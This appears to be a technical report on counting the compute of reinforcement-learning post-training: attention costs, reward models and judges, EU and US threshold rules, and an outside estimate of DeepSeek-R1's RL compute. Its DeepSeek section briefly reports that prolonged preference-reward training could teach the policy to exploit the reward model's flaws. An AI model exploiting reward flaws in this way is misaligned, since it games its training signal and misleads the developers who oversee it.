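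The condition resembles one from Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites in the next footnote. But theirs compares a twelfth of the context length with the *width* of the model. It follows from the formulas above. In a standard transformer the parameters take 24 × layers × width² FLOP per token in a forward pass, and attention takes an average of 2 × layers × context × width. Dividing the second by the first gives

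attention ÷ parameter work = context ÷ (12 × width)

Attention's share of the compute is negligible when the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. For a context of 128,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,700, and large models have widths of that order. Llama 3 70B, for example, has a width of 8,192, so the estimate should include attention at that context length.

Replacing the width with the parameter count makes the test meaningless, because every language model in commercial use would pass it. A model would need significantly more than 10,700 parameters to count as large at 128,000 tokens, and significantly more than 83,000 at a million. Commercial models all exceed both thresholds by a factor of thousands or more.

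*Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025) gives a counterexample, using transformers that process simulations of turbulent flow as long sequences. It reports that, for the same amount of data, training a model with 5 million parameters on sequences of one million tokens takes about as much compute as training a model with 1 billion parameters on sequences of 57,000. The smaller model has 60 times as many parameters as the footnote's threshold, yet its training takes at least 200 times as many operations as the 6PD formula gives, because the formula alone would give the larger model 200 times as many operations as the smaller one.

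The error is also large for ordinary language models. If a developer trained a model shaped like Llama 3 70B on sequences of 128,000 tokens, attention would add 121% to the parameter work. The footnote would allow the simple formula, which would give 45% of the true total. The same guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, but for this model the formula is that accurate only up to about 32,000 tokens, so a developer could follow the footnote and still miss the margin.

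Restoring the word "width" would fix the footnote for standard dense transformers but not for every design. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, so by Kaplan's condition, attention over the context would take as much compute as the parameter multiplications at sequences of 86,000 tokens. In training, the two are equal at 29,000 tokens, because the model has few active parameters for its width and unusually wide attention. As a mixture of experts, it also falls outside the Commission's formula for dense models. A test that works for any full-attention model compares the context length with 4N ÷ a. To keep the omitted attention within 30% of the reported figure, the token-weighted average sequence length should be at most 30% of 4N ÷ a.

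## How much do reward models and judges add?

Besides PPO's critic, the term C_help in the extended rule covers models that score rollouts or simulate a user or a tool while the policy works. These models can account for almost none of a run's operations or for 99% of them, and an outsider can't tell which from the algorithm's name.

### Rule checks, reward models and judges

Rule checks add almost no model FLOP because they run mostly on CPUs. They can still be slow, so DeepSeek ran them alongside generation to hide the delay, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of its paper.

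A reward model takes 2 × its active parameters × the tokens it reads. A judge also writes, at the same 2 operations per parameter per token. For a judge with N_J active parameters, the compute per rollout is

C_judge ≈ 2 × N_J × calls per rollout × (tokens read + tokens written)

The tokens that a reward model or judge reads include the question, the grading instructions and any reference answer, as well as the response. Attention over long texts adds more compute, as it does for the policy.

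*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges in otherwise identical GRPO runs. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts. The other was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a probe, a small classifier that turns the model's internal activations into a score without writing any text. By the same point in training, the writing judge had run for 89,912 seconds and the probe for 8,390, a ratio of 10.7. The difference in model size accounts for a factor of 4.7 if both read the same text once. Most of the rest probably comes from writing, which takes extra operations and is slower per token than reading. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the one trained with the writing judge.

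### A worked example

Suppose the judge is as large as the policy, reads a 10,000-token response and writes a 1,000-token verdict. It processes 11,000 tokens at 2N operations each, or 22,000N in total. The policy uses 8N per token to generate the response and train on it, or 80,000N, so the judge adds 28%. The table shows how this percentage changes with the arrangement, leaving out the tokens in questions and grading instructions.

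| Arrangement | Tokens through the judge, per rollout | Added to an 8N estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads only a 500-token final answer | 1,500 | 4% |
| Reward model reads the response and writes nothing | 10,000 | 25% |
| Judge reads the response and writes one verdict | 11,000 | 28% |
| Four verdicts share one reading | 14,000 | 35% |
| Four verdicts, each with its own reading | 44,000 | 110% |
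| Judge compares every pair among 16 samples | 157,500 | 394% |

Developers often want several verdicts on each response because they grade against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. If the judge's software caches the response, each additional criterion adds only the tokens of its own instructions and verdict. Otherwise, the judge must process the whole response again for each criterion. Readers can't tell which case applies from a recipe that mentions only "rubric rewards".

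Filtering out groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward raises the judge's share of compute, because the judge has to score every rollout first, including those the policy never trains on. If the filter drops half of the rollouts, the policy's average compute per generated rollout falls from 80,000 N to 50,000 N, and the same judge adds 44% instead of 28%.

A recipe with checkable problems may also include a judge. In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems and added a judge's score to the score from a rule check. They limited responses to 15,000 tokens and verdicts to 20,000, so the judge could write more than the policy. The next table applies the formula at those limits to their four pairs of models, using the rounded sizes in the models' names. It also gives the number of chips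 each task received when Zhao and colleagues tuned a system with separate chips for each task.

| Policy | Judge's active parameters | Added to an 8N estimate | Chips for generation | Chips for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 350% | 8 | 8 |
| 7 billion | 3 billion | 25% | 12 | 12 |
| 32 billion | 3 billion | 5% | 16 | 16 |
| 72 billion | 10 billion | 8% | 32 | 32 |

The judge and policy in each pair use the same number of chips but perform very different numbers of operations. If all responses and verdicts reach their maximum lengths, the 9-billion-parameter judge performs 14 times as many operations as its policy does in generation, while the judge for the 32-billion-parameter policy performs about a fifth as many as its policy. Real responses and verdicts would be shorter, which would change these ratios, but chip counts still can't replace token counts for estimating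 compute.

Chips reserved for a judge may also sit idle. *RollArt* (2025) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model had 4 of the 32 chips used for generation and scoring, and those 4 chips averaged 7.4% utilization. Dividing the compute by chip count would assign an eighth of it to the reward model, which is probably far too much. Other systems, such as the one in *RollPacker* (2025), run the judge and the policy on the same chips, so there is no separate chip count to use in an estimate.

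### Comparing samples with each other

Judges' absolute scores for long reports or essays tend to be inconsistent, so some developers have judges compare responses to the same prompt instead. Comparing every pair in a group of G samples takes G × (G − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is 120 for 16 samples and 496 for 32. The judge's compute per prompt therefore grows roughly with the square of the group size, and its compute per rollout grows roughly in proportion to the group size. In the example above, the compute added by the judge would rise from 394% with 16 samples to 814% with 32.

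Caching helps less here than with rubrics. The judge can reuse cached activations for the first response in a pair, but it has to process the second again for each pair, because each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it. With 16 samples, caching reduces the compute the judge adds from 394% to about 230%.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full set of pairs with knockout tournaments. In a tournament of eight samples, the winner of each pair advances, and finding the overall winner takes seven calls. Repeating the tournament three times with new pairings takes 21 calls, against 28 for all pairs. With 16 samples, three tournaments would take 45 calls and all pairs would take 120, because the number of calls in a tournament grows only in proportion to the group size.

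After one epoch, the policy trained with three tournaments scored 52.3 on a benchmark of long research reports, and the one trained on all pairs scored 46.3. After two epochs, the three-tournament policy scored 47.8 and the all-pairs policy scored 50.6, although policies trained with other tournament settings still scored higher than the all-pairs policy. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that tournaments save calls is stronger than the evidence that they improve quality.

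The policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge 72 billion. If the judge had read each complete rollout once, it would have used about 2.5 times as many operations as the policy. Comparing all pairs means reading each rollout seven times, which would raise the ratio to about 18. The grading prompts suggest that the judge saw only the final answers, so the true figures are probably lower, but calculating them requires the average length of those answers, which is not available.

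The judge's compute can't be estimated from running time alone, because running time does not always rise with the number of calls. Comparing all pairs of responses took 88.6 hours, and running three tournaments took 67.8. A single tournament took 59.7 hours with 7 calls per prompt, but scoring each response separately took an average of 11.5 hours with at least 8.

### Models that play a user or a tool

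In agent training, a language model may play the customer, as in *Divergent Paths*, or simulate a tool's output. The same formula applies, with one call per turn. In the earlier 20-turn rollout, the policy writes 300 tokens per turn and a tool returns 700. If a model as large as the policy wrote the 19 tool results and kept its cache between turns, it would process 23,000 tokens and add about 25% to the policy's 186,400 N operations. If it reread the whole history every turn, it would process 266,000 tokens and use almost three times as many operations as the policy.

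A simulated customer usually takes less, because it sees only the messages addressed to it and none of the policy's reasoning or tool results.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes an extreme case. A policy with 7.6 billion parameters learns to suggest ideas for solving hard mathematics problems. To test each rollout's suggestions, a frozen model with 32.5 billion parameters attempts the problem 128 times, and a judge checks every attempt. Each problem has 8 rollouts, so it requires 1,024 attempts and 1,024 verdicts. In a typical step of 413 seconds, the attempts took about 300 seconds, the judging 85, writing the suggestions 18, and updating the policy 10.

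The operations are even more lopsided than the times. A rollout averages about 1,080 tokens with its prompt, so at 8N per token the policy uses 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP. The 128 attempts average 820 tokens each:

2 × (32.5 × 10^9) × 128 × 820 ≈ 6.8 × 10^15 FLOP

That is about 100 times the policy's compute, before counting the judge. An estimate based on the policy alone would give less than 1% of the total.

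### Wilhelm's split into rollouts, updates and feedback

Wilhelm's *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (July 2026) splits the compute budget into three parts, one of which is feedback. Its main measure is the update fraction, the share of total compute that goes into updates.

The experiments trained adapters on Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, with 2 rollouts per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per rollout. One set compared policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at three budgets, from about 1.1 to 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP. Larger policies use more operations per token, so they trained for fewer steps on the same budget. Another set of 108 runs kept the policy at 3 billion parameters and compared four kinds of reward: correct answers only, correct answers plus formatting, partial credit for near misses, and a low-compute imitation of a process reward model, which scores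 each step of a solution. A further 27 runs used a real process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

The runs that earned the most reward had an update fraction of about 0.72 with the three rule-based rewards and 0.44 with the real process reward model. Wilhelm leaves the multipliers in the formulas as symbols, but setting them to 2 operations per parameter for a forward pass and 6 for an update closely reproduces both fractions. With these values, the reward model accounts for about 40% of the run's operations, more than twice as much as the policy's own generation. A reward model that only reads text can therefore use a large part of the compute when it is bigger than the policy.

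The update fraction falls from 0.72 to 0.44 because of how the compute is counted. In both cases, policy updates use about 2.5 times as much compute as generation, and the reward model only adds to the total. Wilhelm also warns against concluding that process reward models need less learning. The low-compute imitation's update fraction of 0.45 is harder to explain, since it implies that the accounting assigns the imitation almost as much compute as the real model.

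The experiments give little guidance on how to divide a budget. If a run trains once on everything it generates, the adapter's size barely affects the update fraction. An adapter with a tenth of the policy's parameters would raise it only from 0.718 to 0.722. Wilhelm fitted curves to predict reward from the update fraction, but in the comparison of model sizes, a constant predicted reward better than any of the curves. The method chosen from these curves identified the right general range in small tests, but further runs did not beat the best reward already found.

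The process reward model brought no clear benefit either. Policies trained with it answered 71.4% of 500 test questions correctly, against 69.8 to 70.8% with the other rewards, and these differences are smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points. When the same judge scored the quality of the reasoning under each reward, the partial-credit rule scored higher, at 0.780 to 0.761.

Wilhelm recommends that papers report total FLOP, the FLOP for rollouts, updates and reward evaluation, and the update fraction. This is sound advice regardless of the experimental results, because a total alone would hide the reward model's 40% share. Papers should also report token counts and model sizes, since the FLOP figures depend on conventions. For example, Wilhelm counts an adapter update as 85% of the FLOP of a full update, but the figure for small adapters is about 67%. Using 67% lowers the update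 fraction to about 0.38 and raises the reward model's share to 44%.

### When reward scoring is negligible

Many estimates include no term for computing rewards. The formulas in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* and in the work of Setlur and colleagues count only passes through the policy and the reference model. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates the price of RL on mathematics problems and calls the cost of checking answers negligible, which is right whenever a program does the checking.

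Cheng, Zhou and colleagues go further and call the time spent on scoring negligible even with a reward model, because scoring needs only a forward pass. A chip can process thousands of tokens of a finished response in parallel, whereas the policy has to generate them one at a time, so scoring takes up little of each step. But parallel processing doesn't reduce the number of operations, and a reward model as large as the policy adds 25% to an 8N estimate. To add less than 1%, the reward model would have to be smaller than 4% of the policy's active parameter count, assuming it processes every token the policy generates.

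When a judge reasons at length before giving its verdict, scoring time is not negligible either. Zhao and colleagues built their system for this case, where scoring needs the same chips as generation and training.

### DeepSeek-R1's reward models

DeepSeek used only rule checks for R1-Zero, so its reward term is close to zero. For R1, it added reward models for general questions, where no program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1 plus an output for the score, so it has about 37 billion active parameters. The helpfulness model processes only the final summary of each response. A separate safety model, probably of the same size, also processes the reasoning.

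DeepSeek used general questions and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second RL stage's 1,700 steps. It found that longer training on these rewards could teach the policy to exploit the reward model's flaws. If the batch stayed at 512 rollouts, as in the first stage, the reward models scored at most 204,800 of the 870,400 rollouts, or 24%.

This is enough for a rough upper limit. Suppose that every rollout in those 400 steps answered a general question, that a reward model read each one once in full, and that all rollouts in the stage had the same length. The reward models would then add 2N per token for 24% of the tokens, which is 6% of an 8N estimate.

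The actual share was probably much smaller. General questions made up a little under half of the RL prompts. In DeepSeek's supervised fine-tuning data, general examples averaged 1,420 tokens and reasoning examples about 6,500. With these proportions and lengths, the reward models add about 0.6%, and less if they mostly read summaries.

DeepSeek's formula for the helpfulness reward takes two responses as input, which could change this result. If the reward model scored responses in pairs during RL as well, and compared every pair among the 16 samples, it would read each response 15 times and the addition would be nearly 10%.

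Building the helpfulness model may also have taken more compute than running it. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times, prompting V3 to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. If responses averaged 1,420 tokens and V3 wrote 2,000 tokens per judgment, labelling and training together took about 14 times as many operations as scoring each rollout once, or 9% of the policy's compute in the second stage. DeepSeek also used compute to label pairs that it then discarded because they had no clear winner.

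To replace these assumptions, an estimator would need to know what share of the questions in the last 400 steps were general, and how those questions were split between helpfulness and safety. The estimator would also need the mean lengths of the summaries and full responses, the number of comparisons per response, the number of pairs V3 judged and the length of its judgments.

### Judges run by another company

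Developers can rent a judge instead of running one. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge ran on Groq's chips, with a separate call for each criterion in the rubric. Each training run took about 26 hours, most of it spent on judging, while the policy's chip drew roughly 200 to 300 watts out of a maximum of 600. Readings from that chip would not include the judge's operations, so an inspector comparing them with a recipe has to leave the rented judge out. The judge still belongs in an estimate of all the compute behind the model. Whether a regulator would count it is a legal question.

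If the developer names an open model as the reward model or judge, its size is public. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used gpt-oss-120B as a judge and lists 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones. The formula takes the active count, and using the total instead would make the judge's compute about 23 times too high.

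Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish either number. Suppose a policy with 37 billion active parameters writes 10,000-token responses, and an outside judge reads each one and writes 1,000 tokens. The judge would add 4% to the policy's compute if it had 5 billion active parameters, and 370% if it had 500 billion.

A judge's price is a poor substitute for its model size when estimating compute. *SeekJudge* (2026), which compares open and closed judges for agents that operate a computer, converts every call into dollars per token. This helps a developer choose a judge, but the price also reflects the seller's margin, hardware and discounts for cached text. The developer can get the token counts from the bill, but only the company that runs the judge can supply its active parameter count.

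## Which of these operations do regulators and databases count?

Two people who start from the same recipe and agree on every token count can still report totals that differ by a factor of two or three, because they disagree about which operations count as training. Laws that set thresholds for training compute need a rule for which operations to include. The most detailed one so far is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

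The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

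### Two definitions of training compute

For most general-purpose models, the annex defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For models with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model belongs in that group, the definition is the cumulative compute used to train the model.

The cumulative definition is wider. It follows a recital of the AI Act on activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that isn't public, they also count the compute used to generate samples they discarded. In the Commission's example, if a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

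Under the annex, providers may leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations, and experiments whose only contribution was what people learned from them. They may also leave out the training of reward models and value functions (including PPO's critic), the training of a parent model used for distillation, the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, and the recomputation of activations to save memory. A provider that counts some of this work still follows the annex.

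The parameter-update definition matters for two lower thresholds. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines.

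### The annex applied to an RL run

The annex mentions value functions and reward models, but the words "reinforcement learning" don't appear in it. The table shows how the annex's text applies to each part of an RL run. "Open" means the text supports more than one answer.

| Part of the run | Parameter-update definition | Cumulative definition |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the policy | Counts | Counts |
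| Generating rollouts that the policy trains on | Open | Counts |
| Generating rollouts that a filter discards | Open | Counts |
| Recomputing the old policy's probabilities | Open | Counts |
| Running the reference model | Open | Counts |
| Running a reward model, judge or critic | Open | Open, but probably counts |
| Simulating a user or a tool | Open | Probably counts |
| Training a reward model or critic | Need not count | Need not count |
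| Test rollouts | Need not count | Need not count |
| Exploratory runs | Need not count | Need not count |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Need not count | Need not count |

The Commission wrote the exclusions for cumulative compute. The table also applies them to the narrower parameter-update definition, because otherwise that definition would count work that the cumulative one excludes.

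The largest open question is whether generation "directly contributes" to updates. One reason to think it does is that updates require rollouts, and most runs generate rollouts for a single update and then discard them. But the Commission covers generated data in a separate paragraph about cumulative compute, which would hardly be necessary if generating data already counted as a direct contribution. The annex's version of the 6ND rule also has no term for generation. The slightly better reading is therefore that the parameter-update definition excludes generation.

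Counting generation could determine whether a company that runs RL on another developer's model becomes a provider. Suppose the original model poses no systemic risk and the updates alone use 10% as much compute as its training did, well under the one-third threshold. If generation accounts for 89% of the policy's operations, as it did in the *Divergent Paths* baseline, including it raises the figure to roughly 90%.

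On a plain reading, running a reward model counts but training it doesn't. The general rule covers everything that contributed to capabilities, and the exclusion covers only compute used to *train* auxiliary models. A provider could reply that the exclusions are only examples, and that scoring rollouts contributes no more directly to the policy's capabilities than training the scorer did. The general rule doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so if running a judge counts, running one rented from another company counts too, even though the provider may not know its size.

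With PPO, the plain reading counts the critic's predictions but not its training. For one epoch with an equal-sized critic and every extra pass, the full coefficient is 20. Excluding the critic's training lowers it to 14, which still includes 2 for the critic's predictions. If the critic and the policy share a network, their training can't be cleanly separated, because one backward pass trains both. The exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but the annex also requires providers to count any compute that directly contributes to updating the model.

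Two of the exclusions could remove far more compute than the Commission probably intended. One covers recomputing activations. An agent's cache also holds activations, so if the software deletes the cache to free memory, a literal reading lets the provider leave out the compute for processing the history again. In the earlier 20-turn example without a cache, that compute is 73% of all operations. The Commission more likely meant recomputation in the backward pass, which adds at most 2N per trained token.

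The other is the exclusion for public synthetic data. The Commission excludes such data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but the wording also covers data the provider itself published. A developer could publish its rollouts and argue that generating them no longer counts. The Commission could answer that generation contributes directly to updates and must always be included, but the annex leaves this point unsettled.

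Test rollouts are clearly excluded only if they are "purely diagnostic". If the developer uses the scores to choose which version of the policy to release, the tests have arguably contributed to the policy's capabilities.

### One run under different readings

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. In an RL run with GRPO, the policy generates 10 trillion tokens, a filter discards half of them, and the policy trains once on the rest. The software recomputes the old probabilities and runs a reference model on the tokens that are left. A judge as large as the policy reads every rollout and writes one token for every ten it reads. Test rollouts add 0.5 trillion tokens, and the trainer recomputes all activations during the backward pass. Each row of the table adds to the one above it. The figures are in units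 of 10^24 FLOP and exclude attention.

| What the estimate includes | RL run | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates only | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Also all generation for training | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Also old probabilities and reference model | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Also the judge | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| Also test rollouts and recomputed activations | 10.3 | 12.7 |

The strictest reading of the parameter-update definition gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the RL run, and the widest reading of the cumulative definition gives 9.2 × 10^24, about three times as much. The systemic-risk threshold uses the cumulative definition. Under it, the whole model's total is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP without the judge model's compute and 11.6 × 10^24 with it, and the law presumes systemic risk only at the higher total.

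The annex requires an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported figure of 9.4 × 10^24 therefore allows for a true value between 6.6 and 12.2 × 10^24, a range that includes the threshold. The annex has no rule for this case. The margin is meant for uncertainty about quantities, such as token counts before a run has finished, so a provider could not use it to justify wrongly leaving out its judge's compute. But providers also have to document their assumptions and method, so a regulator should be able to see which operations they counted.

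Providers may calculate the figure from the model's architecture or from their hardware, and each method has a problem with RL. The annex describes the architecture-based method as multiplying the number of full passes, each a forward and a backward pass, by the operations in a full pass. However, its equation uses the number of *forward* passes instead. The two counts are equal in pre-training, but in the example the policy and reference model process 25 trillion tokens in forward passes and only 5 trillion in backward passes. The equation would give 15 × 10^24 FLOP and the description 3 × 10^24, while the two models actually perform 7 × 10^24.

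The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the average utilisation. If the provider measures utilisation from everything the chips do, the result for the RL run is 10.3 × 10^24 operations. To apply the exclusions, the provider must subtract the test rollouts and recomputed activations, which it can do only if it has logged them separately. Both methods count operations equally, regardless of numerical precision.

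### Can developers trace the compute behind synthetic data?

Before the European Commission finalized the text, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. The submission argues that developers seldom include an entire synthetic dataset in the final training data, and that isolating the compute used to generate the included part is technically infeasible.

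The European Commission kept the requirement, and the objection is largely resolved by its example of the 100 samples. Because the compute for discarded samples also counts, a provider only has to record how much it generated, rather than trace the final data back to particular computations. The same rule applies to solutions collected before a run, as in the experiments of Setlur and colleagues. If a model needs 1,000 attempts to find one correct solution, all 1,000 count.

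Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is still sometimes difficult in pre-training. Under the annex, discarded samples count, but failed synthetic-data experiments whose results are discarded do not. If a developer tries ten ways of generating textbooks and trains on the output of one, the other nine could be classed as either. The annex also doesn't explain how to divide the compute when several models train on the same dataset. The objection is much weaker for RL, because the policy generates most rollouts during the run that uses them, and the software can log every token.

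### The Joint Research Centre study

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends including compute by default and allowing specific exclusions. It defines cumulative compute as all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models. The Commission uses nearly the same phrase for its narrower definition, so readers of both documents can easily confuse the two definitions.

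Erben and colleagues found no standard way to measure training compute across architectures and training methods, and no scientific consensus on which activities to include. They also warn that every definition creates an incentive for designs that follow its wording but not its purpose. An example would be publishing rollouts so that the compute used to generate them is excluded.

One proposal would require providers to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, so that a regulator could investigate large differences. The Commission lets providers choose which one to report. Two estimates would be more useful for RL if both came with a breakdown. In the example, an honest provider could report 12.7 × 10^24 FLOP from its chips and 9.4 × 10^24 from its recipe, and only a list of the excluded work would explain the difference.

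The study also lists what providers should submit with a notification so that the Commission can check their figures: training duration, the number and type of chips, expected utilisation and basic architectural parameters. This is enough for a rough check of pre-training compute, but it leaves out the number of rollouts, their length and the size of any judge, which together determine most of RL compute.

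### California and New York

The American laws explicitly include RL. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

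New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definition, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The original version covered models that also cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from a frontier model. The amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

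These definitions clearly include RL, but they don't specify which operations it consists of. "Computing for" reinforcement learning could easily include generation and judging, and perhaps the training of a reward model, which European providers can leave out. The statutory definitions have no list of exclusions, method of calculation or error margin, and they don't mention synthetic data made for pre-training, which the European rules cover explicitly. If every part of the example were ten times larger, the total would be 9.4 × 10^25 operations without the judge and 1.16 × 10^26 with it, so whether the model crossed the threshold would again depend on whether the judge was counted.

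When a company runs RL on another developer's open model, the American wording appears to add the compute of the original training run to the company's own. Europe's one-third rule instead compares the company's compute with that of the original run.

Both states' laws also cover developers that have started training a model and *intend* to use more than 10^26 operations. A developer can therefore be covered because of its recipe for an unfinished run, even if the run later stops early.

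### Epoch AI's database

Unlike regulators, databases choose which operations to count so that they can compare many models using public information. Epoch AI includes the compute for a pretrained base model in the total for any model built on it, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It treats training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way, or if the developer clearly used a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training.

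By that test, the RL run in the example would probably count as fine-tuning. Someone who compared only the main compute column with a legal threshold might then see 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose cumulative compute under the European rules is 9.4 or 11.6 × 10^24. The documentation has no rule for rollouts, reward models or judges. Its general formula amounts to 6ND for language models, so for RL it covers only the policy updates.

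Like the Commission, Epoch AI ignores numerical precision. Its error margins are far wider than 30%, because it usually works from outside the company. It labels an estimate "confident" if the true value is 90% likely to be within a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 31. With pre-training included, the example's totals range from 5.4 to 12.7 × 10^24, a factor of 2.4. This much disagreement about which operations to count fits within Epoch's "confident" range, but it can change whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

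### Changes in 2026

The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but lists no change to the compute thresholds or to how providers count compute. The summary gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission's own page dates them to 18 July 2025, and the summary's description of them, including the 10^23 threshold, matches the 2025 text.

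The industry submission and Erben and colleagues both recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Erben and colleagues argued that 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when practical experience or technical developments require it, and that the list of exclusions may change.

A formal European standard could also settle the open questions, but none is close. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's researchers update.

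New York's amendment was the main change to a compute definition in 2026. The governor signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must also make its first annual recommendation by that date on whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

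## How close was an outside estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training compute?

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that the RL training of its forerunner, R1-Zero, had taken 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek later published the batch sizes and chip-hours. Redoing the calculation with those figures gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate was roughly 30 times too high. Almost all of the error came from the number of rollouts per step, and most of that may be due to the ambiguous phrase "batch size".

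### The estimate of January 2025

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 described the training loop but gave no batch sizes, so Erdil combined what the paper did show with figures from DeepSeek's earlier work:

- 8,000 steps, from the paper's graphs
- 1,024 questions per step and 64 samples per question, from DeepSeekMath, an earlier mathematics model
- a mean response of 4,000 tokens, from the graph of response length
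- 37 billion active parameters
- 8 FLOP per active parameter per token: 2 for generation, 2 for attention and 4 for the backward pass

The product is

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP

which Erdil gives as 6.1 × 10^23. The policy would have generated about 2 trillion tokens, and RL would have taken almost a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Erdil called the batch figures the biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek might well have used 512 instead of 1,024, which would have halved the result. The coefficient of 8 was also rough. It matches the simplest count for GRPO only by coincidence, because it includes attention but leaves out the reference model and the update's own forward pass.

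### The recipe DeepSeek published

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives most of the missing numbers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 samples per question:

10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million rollouts

Erdil's assumptions imply 524 million, 98 times as many.

The mean response length still has to come from a graph. Erdil's figure of 4,000 tokens applies to roughly the first 8,000 steps, and responses had reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of that period. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and response length jumped. If responses averaged 10,000 to 20,000 tokens over the remaining 2,200 steps, the mean for the whole run was between 5,300 and 7,400. The calculation below uses 6,000, for a total of 32 billion tokens. Prompts add little to this total. Mathematics prompts, for example, average only 122 tokens.

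DeepSeek trained on each rollout once and used a drift penalty, for which the formula in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives 10 FLOP per active parameter per token:

10 × (37 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This leaves out attention, which takes an unusually large amount of compute in this architecture. Attention adds about 3 to the coefficient if every rollout has 6,000 tokens, and about 9 if rollout lengths vary widely both within a step and over the run. A middle value of 16 for the full coefficient gives 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

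The plausible range is about 1.3 to 4 × 10^22. The low end assumes short responses of equal length, while the high end assumes long responses of varying length and an extra pass to recompute the old policy's probabilities. The software may have needed that pass because DeepSeek made several updates from each round of generation.

Two other details in the recipe barely affect the count. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which changes the reference model's weights but not its size. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the system generated text with speculative decoding, using DeepSeek-V3's extra prediction head, which adds roughly a tenth to the generation term.

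### Where the error came from

The table shows how replacing each assumption changes the estimate.

| Quantity | Assumed in January 2025 | Disclosed or recomputed | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | × 1.3 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | ÷ 32 |
| Samples per question | 64 | 16 | ÷ 4 |
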